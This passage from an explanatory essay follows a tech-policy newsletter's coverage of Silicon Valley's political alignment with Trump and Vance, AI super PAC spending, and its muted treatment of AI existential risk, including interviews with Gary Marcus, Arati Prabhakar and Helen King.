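*From Thiel-ism to Trumpism* followed in July, when Trump chose Senator JD Vance as his running mate. Its title refers to Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal. According to the University of Queensland (2025), Thiel's central idea is that the world is stuck and needs bold technological intervention. Robertson introduced Vance as a former venture capitalist and economic nationalist with ties to Catholic integralists, who want the state to serve the Church's teaching. He thought such politics might need a lot of explaining to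 anyone used to the old party divide. Before the 2022 elections, Robertson had written that two venture capitalists might enter the Senate, and one of them, Vance, was elected.

Vance's case also shows how hard it is to infer a politician's policies from his patrons. In *The stakes for tech's future in '24* (2023), the journalist Nancy Scola told Robertson that Vance was among the Republicans who thought the tech industry was too powerful and wanted the government to act. Scola also expected a second Trump administration to focus more on how AI could benefit the United States than on how to make it safe. By May 2026 Politico was describing Trump's push to deregulate the industry, which bore out her forecast.

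Events after the election at first supported Robertson's view. Musk, Andreessen and Andreessen's partner Ben Horowitz had backed the Trump-Vance ticket in July, as The Economist reported in *JD Vance’s rise to Republican VP pick has Silicon Valley tech bros*. Weiss (2024) wrote in *Peter Thiel and the Triumph of the Counter-Elites* that Trump named Musk in November to co-lead a new effort to cut government. By December Trump had also chosen the investor David Sacks as his AI "czar", and the newsletter wrote that Silicon Valley was "set to effectively take power in Washington".

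But the newcomers disagreed about AI policy. Fortune (2024) noted that Musk had signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on the most powerful AI systems and had supported a failed California safety bill, whereas Sacks favored faster development, which might help Musk's rival Altman. Musk had left the government by the end of May 2025. Company leaders have since offered Congress sweeping policy plans that, according to Axios, may prove to be "pipe dreams".

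They and their opponents are now paying for influence in the usual way, through campaign spending. AI-focused super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections, had put $43.3 million into congressional races by July 2026, according to an NPR report carried by the radio station WYSU (2026). Spending on that scale shows that the industry is powerful but lacks total control, since it would otherwise not need to spend the money.

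### AI risk

Robertson has written only a few sentences of his own about the dangers of AI. In May 2023 he called it "a promethean technological moment on par with the printing press or the internet", and added that the average person was "just here for the memes". That November he wrote that arguments about the fate of humanity dominated discussion of AI, "realistic or not". In December he described Musk as an AI "doomer", someone who believes that a runaway system could be a mortal threat to people, and mocked him for wanting to police AI for any trace of "(totally theoretical) superhuman capability".

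Robertson clearly thought AI was historically important. At the end of 2023 he regarded superhuman AI as hypothetical, though he didn't say it was impossible. He doesn't say in any of these editions how likely he thinks extinction is, whether he supported the pause letter, or what he thinks of alignment research, the attempt to ensure that AI systems do what people intend. His sarcasm is mostly about the people involved. When Musk sued OpenAI, Robertson wrote in *Americans wrap their heads around AI* (2024) that both sides made "lofty claims about protecting humanity's best interests".

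Robertson also reported on the debate over whether AI could cause human extinction. At the September 2023 summit, an audience poll found more worry about existential risk than about global competition, though he gave no figures. The same edition summarized an essay by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders that divided the debate's participants into "doomsayers", "reformers" concerned with inequality and "warriors" concerned with China. Robertson asked readers which group they belonged to but did not say which he belonged to.

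His 2024 interviews used the newsletter's standard questions, none of which are about catastrophe, so guests discussed it only if they chose to. In *5 questions for Gary Marcus* (2024), Marcus told him, "I still think AI is stupid; that's why it's dangerous." Marcus reasoned that a model that can't understand the truth is easy to exploit for producing falsehoods. He wanted AI firms to be liable for harm, without the protection that Section 230 of a 1996 law gives websites for what their users post. He also wanted a cabinet-level AI agency and an independent assessment of risks and benefits before a company tries a product on 100 million people.

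Marcus thought policymakers were basing their plans on a "fantasy" that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, was close. He said China would gain little from getting OpenAI's next model first, except the ability to write boilerplate letters faster. He also wouldn't have been surprised if the boom had partly fizzled out. It hasn't, but his case for liability doesn't depend on that forecast, because capable systems can also do harm.

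Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under Biden, was more hopeful. In *5 questions for Arati Prabhakar* (2024), she said that people talk about AI too much as a technology and too little as a series of human choices, such as what data to train it on and whether to let it act in the world. She argued that governments should start by managing the risks and could then "go big" on health, education, clean energy and weather forecasting. She thought every technology was overhyped, and recalled a 1986 breakthrough in superconductors that people had expected to change everything but that only "changed a few things."

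Helen King, who was responsible for AI risk and governance at Google DeepMind, gave the most technical answers. In *5 questions for Google DeepMind's Helen King* (2024), she called the attention to tools for evaluating AI systems "somewhat premature", because researchers hadn't agreed on what a good evaluation was. Even "red-teaming", in which testers attack a system to find its faults, meant different things to different people. King wanted governments to help settle the terms before legislators wrote detailed requirements. Her position is sensible, but it also suits Google DeepMind, which would have to follow those requirements. She then praised the company's Frontier Safety Framework, a set of procedures for spotting AI abilities that could cause severe harm, although it would have to rely on the immature evaluation methods she had just described.

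The year-end selections tended to feature people who were critical of how AI was being discussed. In 2023 Kent Walker of Alphabet, Google's parent company, complained that chatbots distracted from AI's uses in science. François Candelon of Boston Consulting Group asked what junior employees would be worth once AI could write a good first draft. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li said that "doomy rhetoric" about AI sentience drew attention away from immediate and "potentially catastrophic" risks.

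AGI came up directly in the 2024 selection. Kara Frederick of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, recalled that in 2018 people in Washington who mentioned it were considered "quacks and charlatans", and she was astonished to hear industry leaders say it would arrive soon. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, thought "generative AI" was the wrong category for policymakers to discuss. Ben Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, preferred to call the whole field "pattern recognition" and said that fears of machines more intelligent than people had "never panned out".
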